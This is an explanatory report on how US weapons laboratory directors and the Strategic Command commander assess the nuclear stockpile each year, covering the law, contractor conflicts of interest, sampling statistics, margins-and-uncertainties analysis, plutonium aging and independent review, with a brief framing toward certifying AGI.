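# The annual nuclear stockpile assessments by US weapons laboratory directors, and what they suggest for certifying AGI

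## What the annual assessments are and who makes them

In the annual assessments of the US nuclear stockpile, four officials judge whether each type of weapon is still safe and reliable, and whether the country needs an underground nuclear test to resolve a doubt about it. Federal law assigns the task to the commander of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, and to the directors of Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia National Laboratories, the government-owned laboratories that design the weapons. Each director writes a report, often called the director's letter. The Secretaries of Energy and Defense must give it unaltered to the President, who must forward it to Congress.

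Each laboratory's director is employed by the company that runs the laboratory under government contract, so a contractor's employee, not a government official, tells the President whether the weapons in the arsenal work. This arrangement results from how the United States built its first bombs in the 1940s and from its decision to stop nuclear testing in the 1990s.

The arrangement is also relevant to certifying artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions vary, but AGI is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. If a government wanted a signed statement that an AGI system was fit for release, the people best able to judge it would probably work for the firm that built it. The weapons laboratories have faced a similar problem for about thirty years, because their directors assess weapons that the laboratories designed.

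### The three laboratories

Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosive package, the part of a warhead that releases nuclear energy. Sandia engineers most of what surrounds it, including the nonnuclear components that arm and fire the package and control its use. Sandia is also responsible for fitting the finished warhead to the missile or aircraft that carries it. Each weapon is therefore shared between Sandia and one of the other two laboratories. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied the assessments in *Nuclear Weapons* (2007). The report lists Los Alamos and Sandia for the W76 warhead on submarine-launched missiles, and Livermore and Sandia for the W87 on land-based ones. These assignments can change; by 2005, responsibility for the W80, a cruise missile warhead, had passed from Los Alamos to Livermore.

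Under section 6117 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, an official assesses a weapon type only to the extent that he or she is "directly responsible" for its safety, reliability, performance or military effectiveness. Given the laboratories' division of labor, that wording means the director of Los Alamos need not assess Livermore's explosive packages, while Sandia's director must assess part of every weapon.

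The operating companies and their parent organizations in the table come from the Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts*, a list dated July 7, 2026.

| Laboratory | Operating company | Parent organizations | Director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Triad National Security, LLC | Battelle Memorial Institute, University of California, Texas A&M University | Thomas Mason |
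| Lawrence Livermore | Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC (LLNS) | Bechtel National, University of California, Babcock & Wilcox, Amentum | Kimberly Budil |
| Sandia | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia, LLC (NTESS) | Honeywell International | Laura McGill |

Los Alamos National Laboratory's profile *Thomas (Thom) Mason* lists Mason's titles. Budil and McGill were still in their posts when the trade news site ExecutiveGov covered appointments at their laboratories, in *Bart Lounsbury Named General Counsel of LLNL* in August 2026 and *Sandia Names Rob Leland Chief AI Officer* in early autumn.

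### Government-owned, contractor-operated

This arrangement is usually called government-owned, contractor-operated, or GOCO. The government owns the site and equipment, and a contractor employs the staff and runs the work. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a separately organized agency inside the Department of Energy, oversees the laboratories, sets their objectives and pays the contractors.

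NNSA's *System of Management and Operating Contracts* traces this model to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic weapons. The Army Corps of Engineers used contracts to attract and keep scientists and engineers. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 wrote the practice into law by letting the new Atomic Energy Commission hire private organizations to operate government-owned facilities. NNSA still runs its eight laboratories, plants and sites this way.

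The three operators are "private" in the sense that none is part of the federal government, and each holds its laboratory only for the length of a contract. Honeywell, a commercial corporation, is the sole parent of Sandia's operator, and Bechtel, a commercial engineering firm, has a share in Livermore's. But Triad, which runs Los Alamos, consists of a nonprofit research institute and two public universities.

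Those contracts are long, but the laboratories outlast them. Livermore opened in 1952, and LLNS took over only in October 2007. The Department of Energy's list shows the LLNS contract ending on September 30, 2026, but NNSA reports a formal extension to September 2031, with the possibility of one more year. The later date is probably right, because NNSA manages the contract and explicitly describes the extension. The same list shows the Sandia contract ending on April 30, 2027. NNSA has since moved to keep NTESS there for up to ten more years, through April 2037, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends Sandia Management Contract By Up to 10 Years*. The agency sought no other offers for the extension, which could be worth about $63.55 billion.

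### One person, two posts

A director is usually also president of the company that operates the laboratory. Mason is director of Los Alamos and president and chief executive of Triad. When Budil became director of Livermore in 2021, she also succeeded her predecessor as president of LLNS, according to *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Names Kim Budil New Director* in The Independent, a local newspaper. The article listed the yearly assessment for the US President among her duties.

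A director's title depends on the document. Congress treats Budil as the head of a national security laboratory, who owes an assessment in that capacity. But the signature block lists her as president of LLNS on the plan NNSA uses to evaluate the company for fiscal 2026 and decide how much of its fee it has earned. These two roles create a clear conflict of interest.

The companies' boards have a visible part in appointing directors. The chair of LLNS announced Budil's appointment to the Livermore staff. At Sandia, Rich DeGraff publicly endorsed McGill, who took office on May 1, 2025. DeGraff chaired the NTESS board and was also president of a division of Honeywell Aerospace, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *National security leader Laura J. McGill named next director of Sandia Labs*. The boards can overlap. Jay Sures, a regent of the University of California, already chaired the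 LLNS board when Triad named him as its next chair in December 2023, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Triad announces Jay Sures as new chair of the board* (2023). Los Alamos and Livermore are supposed to be rivals who check each other's work, so the shared chair is worth knowing about, although nothing in the announcement suggests that he had any part in the assessments.

All three directors knew the work before they took the job. Budil had spent 34 years at Livermore and was running its weapons program when the company picked her. McGill had been Sandia's deputy director for nuclear deterrence since 2021. Mason, a physicist, led Oak Ridge National Laboratory for a decade and then went to Battelle, one of Triad's parents, where he oversaw the six national laboratories it manages or co-manages.

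### The military assessor and the Council

The commander of Strategic Command writes a separate assessment. His command picks the targets for nuclear weapons and prepares the war plan, so he has to consider military effectiveness as well as safety, reliability and performance. He relies on a group of advisers for the technical side. According to GAO, most of them are retired from the laboratories or the military services or have senior experience at defense contractors.

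All four reports also go to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Defense and Energy Departments that Congress set up in 1987. The Council assembles the yearly submission to the President and writes a summary of it. GAO's 2007 description of the Council's members includes the Strategic Command commander and the NNSA administrator but no laboratory director. The directors therefore supply the judgment on the explosive packages and their components, while government officials compile the submission.

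### From the end of testing to a legal duty

Until 1992 the United States could settle a serious doubt about a warhead by exploding one underground in Nevada. GAO describes these tests as critical to evaluating and certifying warheads at the time. In 1992 the country began a unilateral moratorium on nuclear tests, and in 1993 the Department of Energy, directed by the President and Congress, set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program to understand the physics of the weapons well enough to vouch for them without such tests.

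Someone still has to decide from a research program's data whether the weapons would work. In 1995 President Clinton announced his support for a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would forbid all nuclear test explosions. In the same statement, he ordered a new yearly report on whether the weapons remained safe and reliable under such a ban.

The two announcements were linked. A permanent test ban is risky for a country that relies on its warheads, because one type might develop a fault that only a test could resolve. Clinton therefore put a condition on American participation, which officials called Safeguard F. If the Secretaries of Energy and Defense informed the President that a test was critical to confidence in a weapon's safety or reliability, he would, in consultation with Congress, be prepared to withdraw from the treaty. This condition was useful only if the Secretaries regularly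 received technical advice on whether a test was needed, which the annual assessment gave them. This is also why the assessors must answer a question about testing every year, even when nobody expects the answer to be yes.

In 1996 the Nuclear Weapons Council issued guidance that set out a procedure for carrying out the President's order. Clinton sent the treaty, with Safeguard F attached, to the Senate in 1997, and the Senate rejected it in 1999. But the moratorium stayed in place as national policy, so the problem that had led to the assessments remained, and in 2001 President George W. Bush confirmed that they would continue.

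Until 2002, the requirement rested on presidential direction, so a later president could have dropped it. Congress then wrote it into section 3141 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2003, which became law on December 2, 2002. The act made whoever held the offices of laboratory director and commander responsible for the assessments. It also required more than the 1996 procedure had, including red teams, which are groups of experts from all three laboratories who must challenge an assessment before the director relies on it.

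Congress has since amended the provision. The NNSA administrator may now set up "dual validation teams", in which experts from one design laboratory run their own calculations and experiments on the other's warhead. If the President fails to forward the reports on time, the directors and the commander must now brief the defense committees of Congress themselves. Neither addition appears in GAO's 2007 account of the law.

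The statute's section number has changed, which can confuse anyone following older references. According to an editorial note in the U.S. Code, section 3141 became section 4205 of the same act in November 2003, and the codifiers placed it at section 2525 of title 50, which covers war and national defense. In December 2025 Public Law 119-60 repealed that section, and the duty is now in section 6117 of title 10, which covers the armed forces. The move seems to have been administrative. In the official print of the old section, the U.S. Code's *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress*, the provisions on who must assess, on red teams and on what a director must report match the present ones word for word, apart from a cross-reference to another section that also moved. Most writing on the subject, and almost all of it from before 2026, cites 50 U.S.C. 2525.

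### Assessment and certification

In his 1995 statement, Clinton used the word "certification" for the new yearly requirement. The people who make the assessments avoid the word because it already has another meaning in their field.

NNSA and laboratory officials told GAO that certification is the process by which the laboratory directors first establish that a particular warhead or bomb meets its requirements. Of the three sets of requirements, the military characteristics describe how the weapon must perform, including the size of its explosion. The stockpile-to-target sequence describes the normal and abnormal conditions it must withstand from storage through delivery. The interface requirements cover its compatibility with the missile or aircraft. The first two documents come from the Air Force or the Navy, so a director who certifies a weapon is declaring that it meets the customer's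 written specifications.

A weapon stays certified, with no yearly renewal, until somebody decertifies or retires it. The annual assessment covers whether each type still meets the standards to which the directors first certified it. For example, if a warhead was certified in the 1980s with the help of underground tests, today's director has to decide whether it still meets those standards after decades of aging and any repairs or replaced parts.

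Certifying a new weapon design requires different evidence from assessing it each year. The annual assessment is a judgment of how the weapon has changed from an existing baseline, which for older weapons includes actual nuclear explosions. The assessment is easier in that respect, but it depends on the original certification. If the certification missed a flaw, a finding that the weapon still meets the same standard would be of limited comfort.

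### What the letter cannot do

A director's letter is advice, so a director who concludes that a test is necessary must identify it but cannot order it. On carrying out such tests, the statute requires only an assessment of how ready the country is to conduct them "if directed by the President to do so". Defense Daily's *NNSA’s Williams* reports that when a reporter asked Brandon Williams, the NNSA administrator, about President Trump and a return to testing, he likewise replied that "the president will make all of these decisions."

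A full assessment cycle takes about 14 months, which is too long for the letter to serve as an emergency warning. Agency and congressional officials told GAO that if a problem arose that only a nuclear test could resolve, the Secretaries, the President and Congress would hear of it immediately, outside the annual process. A letter that reports no need for a test therefore describes the condition of the stockpile over the past cycle, and the technical work behind it is several months old by the time Congress reads it.

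The letter has no role in any decision to use a weapon. Strategic Command draws up the war plan, and its planners get their reliability figures from a separate report that NNSA issues twice a year. The laboratories repeat those figures in the technical reports that the directors draw on.

An unfavorable assessment has no automatic consequence under section 6117. A director who lost confidence in a warhead would have to report it, and the Secretaries and the President would have to pass the report on unchanged, though they could add comments. They, the military and Congress would then decide whether to repair the weapon, replace it, test it or rely on a different one.

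## Gathering the evidence on each weapon

A director's letter is based on a longer technical document called the annual assessment report. Sandia and the laboratory responsible for the explosive package write one for each weapon type. The report describes what recent inspections found, whether the package would still produce the required yield (the energy of its explosion) and how reliable the whole weapon is. Los Alamos National Laboratory says its own assessment is roughly 100 pages long, with contributions from more than 1,000 people.

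Each report goes through three to five drafts, according to GAO's 2007 study. One program manager per weapon type is responsible for the technical content, and officials from the other laboratories, the military and NNSA comment on the drafts. NNSA sets the format and deadlines. It also tells the laboratories not to use the reports to argue for particular upgrades, facilities or technologies. They have an incentive to do so, because a laboratory that reports a gap in its knowledge often wants government funding for an experiment to fill it.

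### Taking weapons apart

Much of the evidence comes from surveillance, the yearly program of inspecting and testing weapons from the active stockpile. NNSA picks the weapons at random. Workers at the production plants take them apart and inspect them, and specialists test them on the ground or in flight. The flight tests use mock weapons under realistic conditions.

Random selection lets the laboratories draw conclusions about a whole weapon type from a few examples. Suppose 10% of the weapons of one type have a defect. The chance that one randomly chosen weapon is free of it is 0.9, so the chance that 11 weapons are all free of it is 0.9^11, or about 31%. Inspectors would therefore have about a 69% chance of finding at least one defective weapon. With 22 weapons, the chance rises to about 90%.

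Rarer defects are much harder to find. The chance that a sample includes at least one weapon with the defect is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the share of weapons with the defect and n is the number sampled.

| Share of weapons with the defect | Chance of finding a case in 11 | Chance of finding a case in 22 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 90% |
| 5% | 43% | 68% |
| 1% | 10% | 20% |

To have a 90% chance of finding a defect that affects 1% of the weapons, inspectors would need a sample of about 230. These figures are a little optimistic, because the formula assumes that inspectors recognize the defect whenever they see it. The sample sizes are illustrations, since GAO's account of the program does not give the number of weapons sampled from each type. Without that number, an outsider cannot calculate how common a defect could be and still go undetected.

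When a test turns up something that may need more analysis, the laboratories open a significant finding investigation. Investigators try to establish what caused the problem, how many weapons have it, and whether it affects performance, safety or reliability. For example, a cracked part could come from a clumsy repair to one weapon or from a bad production batch that could affect many. NNSA tracks the investigations through quarterly reports, and the annual assessment report must include their implications for the weapon. Los Alamos officials told GAO that difficulty resolving an investigation can also show where the laboratory's scientific tools need improvement.

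If the problem turns out to be serious, the government can repair or retire the weapons, or it can approve an exception to the military requirement that they no longer meet. A certified weapon may therefore not meet all its original standards. Lewis (2009), in *JASON LEP Study*, quotes a finding by JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, that the government had modified the requirements for some warheads to keep them certified. JASON attributed these changes to a better understanding of how the weapons had performed all along, not to aging or later changes to the weapons. It added that refurbishment could restore all but one of the original major requirements if anyone wanted that. The modified requirements may well have been sensible, but a reader of an assessment should know whether the weapon has met the old standard or a new one.

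Surveillance also depends on plants keeping up with the schedule, and in the mid-2000s they fell behind. The assessment reports that GAO reviewed described testing backlogs, caused partly by limitations at the Pantex Plant in Texas. The Department of Energy's inspector general published an audit of surveillance testing in October 2006. It was a follow-up audit, which suggests the problem was not new. NNSA officials acknowledged that the backlogs affected the laboratories' ability to make a complete assessment.

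Laboratory officials were less worried, at least about the production side, because the weapons had been in the stockpile for decades and they understood how the plants had made them. That reasoning is fair for known faults but weaker for faults that appear only at ages no weapon of that type has reached before, and the same reports stressed that weapons were outlasting their original design lives. By the table's figures, examining 11 weapons instead of the planned 22 cuts the chance of finding a defect present in 10% of weapons from 90% to 69%. These backlogs are about twenty years old, however, and are not evidence about Pantex today.

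### Simulating what nobody can test

Sandia can test many of its components one at a time, but Los Alamos and Livermore cannot do this with the explosive package because its parts interact within a very short time, at extreme temperatures and pressures. According to GAO's 2006 review of the laboratories' methods, some parts of the package cannot be tested at all outside a nuclear explosion.

The laboratories therefore simulate the explosion on computers and check the simulations against records of past tests. The United States conducted 1,054 nuclear tests, ending with Divider on September 23, 1992. The classified library at Los Alamos keeps drawings of the parts, instrument layouts and data from these tests. Staff can simulate an old test, compare the result with the recorded data, and improve the model. They also update the model with data from surveillance and from experiments on the weapons'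 materials.

There were many old tests, but they are less useful for this than you might expect, because designers usually ran them to find out whether a weapon worked. GAO found that only a few were designed to collect data on the uncertainties in a particular part of the package.

The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, part of a 2009 study of the laboratories' methods, raised another difficulty. The simulation codes contain adjustable values, which users set to figures that seem reasonable and best fit a chosen set of data. A model adjusted this way will reproduce the tests it was fitted to, so the good fit is only weak evidence that it is right about a weapon in a different condition. The study committee said it was unclear how to estimate a simulation's accuracy for an experiment nobody has done yet, and that any such estimate relied heavily on expert judgment.

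The committee also found that the codes modeled some physical processes only crudely and left others out. Even the best computers lacked the memory and speed to run the most detailed physics at full resolution. Faster computers have probably eased that problem since 2009, but the codes would still omit any process that nobody has recognized as important.

### Margins and uncertainties

The laboratories use a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties, or QMU, to turn simulations and test data into a judgment. Los Alamos and Livermore began developing it in 2001. Their weapons managers, Goodwin and Juzaitis, described it as a common framework in a founding paper, *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*.

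Experts first draw up a "watch list" of the factors that most affect whether the weapon works. One such factor is the yield of the primary, the weapon's first stage, which must release enough energy to set off the second. For each factor, analysts estimate the value the weapon will reach and the threshold it must exceed. The margin, M, is the gap between these two best estimates. The uncertainty, U, is how far the actual value might fall below its estimate, plus how far the true threshold might lie above the estimated one.

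If M is greater than U, the weapon passes even when both errors reduce the margin. Analysts often report the ratio M/U, which should be well above 1.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a factor must reach at least 50 units and simulations put it at 62. The estimate might be 2.5 units too high and the threshold 1.5 units too low. New data on aging then lower the best estimate to 60 and show that it could be as much as 5.5 units too high.

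| | Before the aging data | After the aging data |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 62 | 60 |
| Threshold | 50 | 50 |
| Margin (M) | 12 | 10 |
| Uncertainty (U) | 4 | 7 |
| M/U | 3 | about 1.4 |

The weapon still passes, since 10 is greater than 7, but with much less room to spare. Most of the fall in the ratio comes from the increased uncertainty. If only the margin had changed, the ratio would be 2.5, and if only the uncertainty had changed, it would be about 1.7. A falling ratio can therefore mean that the weapon has become worse, that scientists have found they know less about it than they thought, or both. Better experiments might reduce U without any change to the weapon, while raising M usually requires changing it.

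A director cannot judge how worried to be from the ratio of 1.4 alone, partly because the laboratories had not agreed on what U meant. The National Academies found no universal agreement on whether it stood for one standard deviation or two. If the total uncertainty in the example followed a bell curve, the chance of missing the threshold would be about 8% with U as one standard deviation and about 0.2% with U as two. The laboratories generally treated U as an attempt to cover the whole range of possible error, in which case neither percentage would apply, but they acknowledged that they could not be sure they had covered it.

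GAO had found other disagreements in 2006. Livermore and Los Alamos accepted the same basic principles but calculated and combined uncertainties differently. An earlier technical review commissioned by NNSA reported differing and sometimes diverging views of what QMU was. NNSA claimed that QMU's development and implementation were 10% complete at the end of fiscal 2004, but its officials could not show how they had measured that. NNSA replied that the laboratories were already using QMU effectively and that GAO had given it too little credit.

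The experts also use judgment to choose the factors for the watch list. If they leave off one that matters, every ratio they calculate can look acceptable even though the weapon has a serious fault.

Despite all this, the National Academies called QMU a sound and valuable framework and recommended that the laboratories use it more. They thought M/U was most useful for following one weapon over time, for example to decide when to replace a bottle of gas that deteriorates with age. This seems right, because a change in the ratio is informative even if the ratio's exact meaning is debatable, provided the analysts have not changed their method. The committee also said that QMU alone cannot support an assessment, and that experienced designers would always have to direct and interpret the work.

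### Combining components into one reliability figure

The Department of Energy defines a weapon's reliability as "the probability of achieving the specified yield, at the target," throughout its life and under the conditions it is required to withstand. Los Alamos and Livermore use QMU to support the reliability figure for the explosive package. Sandia estimates the reliability of the nonnuclear components, using test statistics and its own version of QMU, and combines all the probabilities into one number for each weapon type.

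In the simplest case, every component has to work and each fails independently, so the weapon's reliability is the product of the components' reliabilities. A weapon with 20 components that are each 99.5% reliable would then be only about 90% reliable. If either of two components can do the same job, and each works 95% of the time, at least one will work 99.75% of the time, provided they fail independently. The backup is worth much less if a single cause, such as an aging material they share, can disable both.

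The same problem arises for whole weapons, and the National Academies used a contrived example to explain it. In one case, loose manufacturing makes 10% of a weapon type fail while the other 90% work. A planner who assigns two of these weapons to a target has a 99% chance that at least one will work. In the other case, the weapons are practically identical, but scientists are unsure about a property of the material inside them, so there is a 90% chance that they all work and a 10% chance that none do. Assigning more weapons of that type to the target leaves the chance of success at 90%.

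Both situations could appear in a report as "90% reliable," although the possibility that a whole weapon type will fail is clearly worse for a country that depends on it. The committee recommended separating the two kinds of uncertainty as far as possible when explaining results to decision makers, but noted that this is often difficult.

Sandia's component figures also had weaknesses at that time. *Toward a More Rigorous Application of Margins and Uncertainties* (Diegert, Klenke and colleagues, 2007) set out a framework for using QMU at the laboratory. But when the National Academies asked about progress, Sandia managers said they understood margins better but still had much work to do on uncertainties. One senior manager described quantifying uncertainty as a goal the laboratory had not yet reached.

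### Plutonium aging

Plutonium aging is the best public example of how hard it can be to agree on a single input to these assessments. The first stage of every US nuclear weapon contains a plutonium core called a pit. Radioactive decay gradually damages the metal, although a process called annealing repairs some of the damage. The important question is how long a pit lasts before the damage uses up too much of the weapon's margin. JASON calls this the pit's lifetime, and it varies by weapon type.

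Pits in the stockpile are roughly 37 to 48 years old (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026, *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*). The oldest were only about 14 when the United States stopped nuclear testing, so no nuclear test can have shown how these pits behave at their present age.

In 2006 Los Alamos and Livermore each completed a study of pit aging, and JASON reviewed the work. Lewis (2006) reported JASON's conclusion that most pit types had credible lifetimes of at least 100 years. For the others, the laboratories had proposed or begun countermeasures. Livermore studied aging again in 2012, and *Don't Pull the Trigger* (2026), a Common Dreams opinion piece that opposes new pits, quotes the laboratory as finding "no unexpected aging issues" in plutonium artificially aged to 150 years. That is encouraging, but the wording doesn't rule out aging effects that the scientists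 had expected.

JASON became more cautious in *Pit Aging* (2019), a letter to NNSA. It reported that experiments had by then found changes in both naturally and artificially aged plutonium. JASON saw no impending problem for the stockpile, but it warned that analysts might be using simulation codes outside their valid range when they apply them to aged pits, the same weakness the National Academies had described in general terms ten years earlier. JASON also criticized the previous decade's research for giving aging too little priority. It urged the government to restart pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible," because even on a favorable schedule the stockpile would eventually include some 80-year-old pits.

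The letter also listed ways to increase the margin, M, without making new pits. One is to change the gas that boosts the first stage's yield, which the laboratories had already done or were doing. Another is to modify the high explosive, but JASON advised care because such changes could take a weapon further from the design that the old tests had covered, and so increase U as well as M.

NNSA agreed with JASON's findings when it sent the letter to Congress in April 2020, and said it was on a path to making at least 80 pits a year during 2030. In 2021 it began a ten-year research plan on aging. GAO later reviewed the plan for the House Armed Services Committee.

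Congress then asked JASON to evaluate that research. The group's unclassified summary, *Plutonium Aging* (March 25, 2026), concluded that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the problems observed so far do not call present weapons performance into question. JASON expected updated margins and uncertainties for each weapon type by fiscal 2030. It was wary of some statistical analyses, especially those that reuse historical data from experiments designed for other purposes. It wanted outsiders to rigorously review these analyses before anyone relied on them for major decisions.

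The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that had published a report critical of NNSA's pit plans, requested the summary under the Freedom of Information Act. NNSA blacked out the entire text, as the group announced on July 15 in *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026). NNSA reversed itself in August and released the full summary.

Critics of the pit program saw the study's results as support for their position. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) argued that the findings cast doubt on NNSA's claim that the country urgently needs new pits to replace aging ones. In October, Spaulding and Asplund wrote that the study did not support making 80 pits a year, much less 205. They also pointed out that JASON had dropped the urgent tone of its 2019 letter.

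The critics are right that JASON found no emergency and that its summary specifies no production rate, but some of them claim more than JASON did. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* says in its headline that aging was not affecting existing weapons, whereas JASON reported gradual changes that are so far too small to put performance in doubt. JASON also recommended establishing the ability to make pits in case aging causes problems later. Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, reported both parts of JASON's conclusion.

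Much of the argument over pits comes from people answering different questions. The annual assessment covers whether the weapons work now, and the published evidence on plutonium supports a fairly confident yes. How many pits to make for the 2040s depends on forecasts of aging, how long a factory takes to build and how many warheads the country wants. A director could reasonably have no concern about this year's stockpile and still favor new pits.

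Los Alamos both studies how plutonium pits age and makes them, so its scientific conclusions affect its own budget. A laboratory in that position needs reviewers with no stake in the answer. NNSA's attempt to withhold the reviewers' unclassified summary made it harder for outsiders to trust the process.

### The condition of the facilities

Learning more about plutonium requires subcritical experiments that the United States cannot yet fully carry out. In these experiments, researchers compress plutonium with high explosives, as in a weapon, but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. NNSA is building two underground facilities in Nevada for this work. JASON wants the experiments there to begin before fiscal 2030 if possible, and no later than fiscal 2035.

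The earlier date already looks unachievable. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), published in July, examined the scientific facilities that support the stockpile. The three construction projects for the Nevada installations will cost a total of about $3.3 billion, and NNSA expects to finish them between fiscal 2030 and 2033. The most expensive has slipped by three years since 2023, and its estimated cost has risen from $1.8 billion to more than $2.2 billion. Another was supposed to cost at most $125.5 million and be ready in fiscal 2026, but NNSA now expects to spend $233.2 million and finish in fiscal 2030. The updated pit assessments due by fiscal 2030 will therefore probably lack most of this evidence.

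Some existing facilities are also wearing out. Livermore's National Ignition Facility, a giant laser, and Sandia's Z machine, which uses pulses of electricity, let researchers study matter at temperatures and pressures like those in a nuclear explosion. GAO reported that the two facilities, nearly 20 and 30 years old respectively, need refurbishment to reduce the risk of catastrophic failure as they keep operating. NNSA has estimated that this will cost $302 million for the National Ignition Facility and $118 million for Z through about 2031.

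Sandia's Annular Core Research Reactor, which tests how weapon parts withstand radiation, is near the end of its life. Its planned replacement could cost about $2 billion to $3.9 billion and will not be complete until fiscal 2038. If the old reactor fails before then, the laboratory may have no equivalent, since NNSA and its contractors describe these facilities as one of a kind.

NNSA's internal plan of July 2024 contained 46 such investments over 20 years, of which GAO counted 35 as new construction. Only seven had detailed cost estimates in the department's fiscal 2026 budget request. NNSA had not updated the plan since, even though delays and congressional decisions had changed its priorities.

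The tools may still be adequate for this year's assessment. Each director's letter must state whether they are, and laboratory officials told GAO in 2007 that tools could be adequate without being able to answer every question that might arise. They also acknowledged that tools that were adequate then might not remain so. A director could therefore truthfully call the tools adequate even when an important machine was close to failing.

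The laboratories' staff may be harder to replace than the machines. QMU relies on expert judgment at nearly every step, and GAO reported as early as 2006 that experienced designers were retiring. A designer who was 30 at the last test would now be 64. When NNSA asked its contractors what additional scientific staff they would need over 20 years, they estimated an extra $1.2 billion a year, more than NNSA had expected to spend on staff, programs and facilities combined. The laboratories had understood the question in different ways, so NNSA considered the figures unreliable and left them out of its plan. After GAO recommended a proper analysis, NNSA said it would complete one by December 2027.

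## Having others challenge the evidence

Before signing the letter, a laboratory director hears from people who did not do the underlying work. A red team reads the assessment and questions the staff who wrote it. A dual validation team from the rival design laboratory may also reanalyze the weapon. The commander of Strategic Command has separate advisers.

| | Red team | Dual validation team | Strategic Command's advisers |
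|---|---|---|---|
| Required by law | Yes | No | No |
| Members | Experts from all three laboratories, some retired | Experts from the rival design laboratory | Mostly retired laboratory and military staff |
| Evidence | Draft reports, interviews, briefings | All inspection and nuclear test data, plus their own calculations | Briefings from the laboratories, NNSA and the military |
| Reports to | The director under review | The director under review | The commander |
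| Main limit | No budget or experiments | The director picks the issues | Less technical depth |

### The red team

*The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) describes the red team's yearly routine at Los Alamos. The director charters the team in February. Its members read drafts of the annual assessment reports, interview staff and take part in briefings to the director. They deliver a written report in August, and the director signs the letter by the end of September.

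GAO found in 2007 that red team members could interview employees without telling management first. But the teams had no budget of their own and could not run experiments or gather data, so they could only ask questions and make recommendations.

These limits determine which mistakes a red team is likely to find. Suppose designers say a part will last another ten years, based on five measurements. The red team can ask why five are enough, or notice that another report gives a different figure for the same material, but it cannot take a sixth measurement. If the claim depends on a flawed computer code that still produces plausible results, the team will probably miss the flaw.

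The team reports to the director of the laboratory it criticizes. A Los Alamos official told GAO that the laboratory's director and senior weapons managers received the findings, while Livermore and Sandia shared theirs more widely with staff. The director's letter must summarize and discuss the team's findings and recommendations, so the director cannot simply leave the criticism out. But the director is responsible for that summary, and section 6117 of the U.S. Code gives the team no right to approve it or to send its own report to anyone else.

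### The rival laboratory

Los Alamos and Livermore can check each other in more depth, because both know how to design an explosive package. By law, a dual validation team must have access to inspection and underground test data for every weapon in the stockpile, not only the one it is evaluating.

NNSA is not required to set up these teams, but the laboratories have them and call them Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Teams. The directors of the two design laboratories and NNSA started the practice in 2008, and Congress later authorized and funded it, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). In 2020 Shalles listed four teams at Livermore, covering the B61 bomb and the W76, W78 and W88 warheads, all Los Alamos weapons.

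The director first specifies the issues to examine. The team then simulates the weapon with its own model and compares the result with the military requirements. Los Alamos and Livermore use different codes and physics models, including different descriptions of how plutonium responds to pressure. Similar answers from both laboratories are therefore better evidence than an answer from one. When the answers differ, the teams have to work out why. Comparing their descriptions of plutonium in detail settled some long-standing disagreements and reduced the uncertainty in the simulations.

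The law requires the teams to run their own experiments, but it is less clear that they do. The National Academies described the teams' work as modeling and simulation. Shalles wrote that the teams concentrate on nuclear performance and may also look at subjects such as metallurgy, but did not mention experiments.

Livermore's written reports also arrive after the Los Alamos director has signed the letter. Its teams give Los Alamos technical staff a preliminary report in April, brief the director in August and submit the written reports in December. Wallace (2018), writing as director of Los Alamos in *Developing the Annual Assessment*, said that both the red team and Livermore's teams had briefed him before he signed. A briefing may be enough when everything is fine, but if Livermore had found a serious problem, a director would presumably want the full analysis before signing.

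Sandia has no rival of this kind, because no other US organization has the same range of expertise in nonnuclear weapon parts. Sandia can test many of those parts, which reduces the problem. It also has a team that assesses the safety, security and reliability of its systems. Members serve for up to three years, work separately from the projects they review and report to the director, but none come from outside Sandia.

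### Strategic Command's assessment

The commander of Strategic Command relies on a Stockpile Assessment Team, which holds a conference each June that lasts about a week. The laboratories, NNSA and the military services brief the team on every weapon, and the team tells them beforehand which topics to cover. For the 2006 cycle, it asked Los Alamos and Livermore about their progress with QMU, the method of comparing margins with uncertainties, and about their study of plutonium lifetimes.

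The team then tells the commander how confident it is in each weapon, whether a nuclear test is warranted and where it disagrees with the laboratories or NNSA. The commander combines this advice with information from his staff and the military services, such as how many weapons the command needs. His report must also discuss what could replace any weapon type found deficient, which the directors do not have to address.

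The assessors do not always agree. In the 2005 cycle, according to GAO, the commander and the laboratory directors differed over the long-term need for nuclear testing. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore also differed over whether their scientific tools were adequate. These disagreements suggest that the officials were forming their own views.

Much of the team's technical information still comes from the laboratories it is checking. The National Academies concluded that the team's review was not as deep as a true peer review. Committee members associated with the process nevertheless considered it very valuable in ensuring that the warheads were reliable. They may be right, though their involvement gave them a reason to favor it.

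### A small field

Few people know enough about nuclear weapons to review them, and most of the expertise is in a handful of laboratories and contractors, so the same people review them repeatedly. John Foster, for example, was one of three members of a panel that reviewed weapon safety for Congress in 1990. He later chaired the panel that reported to the Senate Armed Services Committee on the reliability, safety and security of the stockpile (Agnew, Foster and colleagues, 2002).

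Honest reviewers can still share the blind spots of the people they review. Suppose a laboratory's own team and a second team each miss 10% of serious faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of faults will get past both. But if half of the first team's misses come from an assumption that both teams share, the second team will miss those faults too, and at least 5% will get past both.

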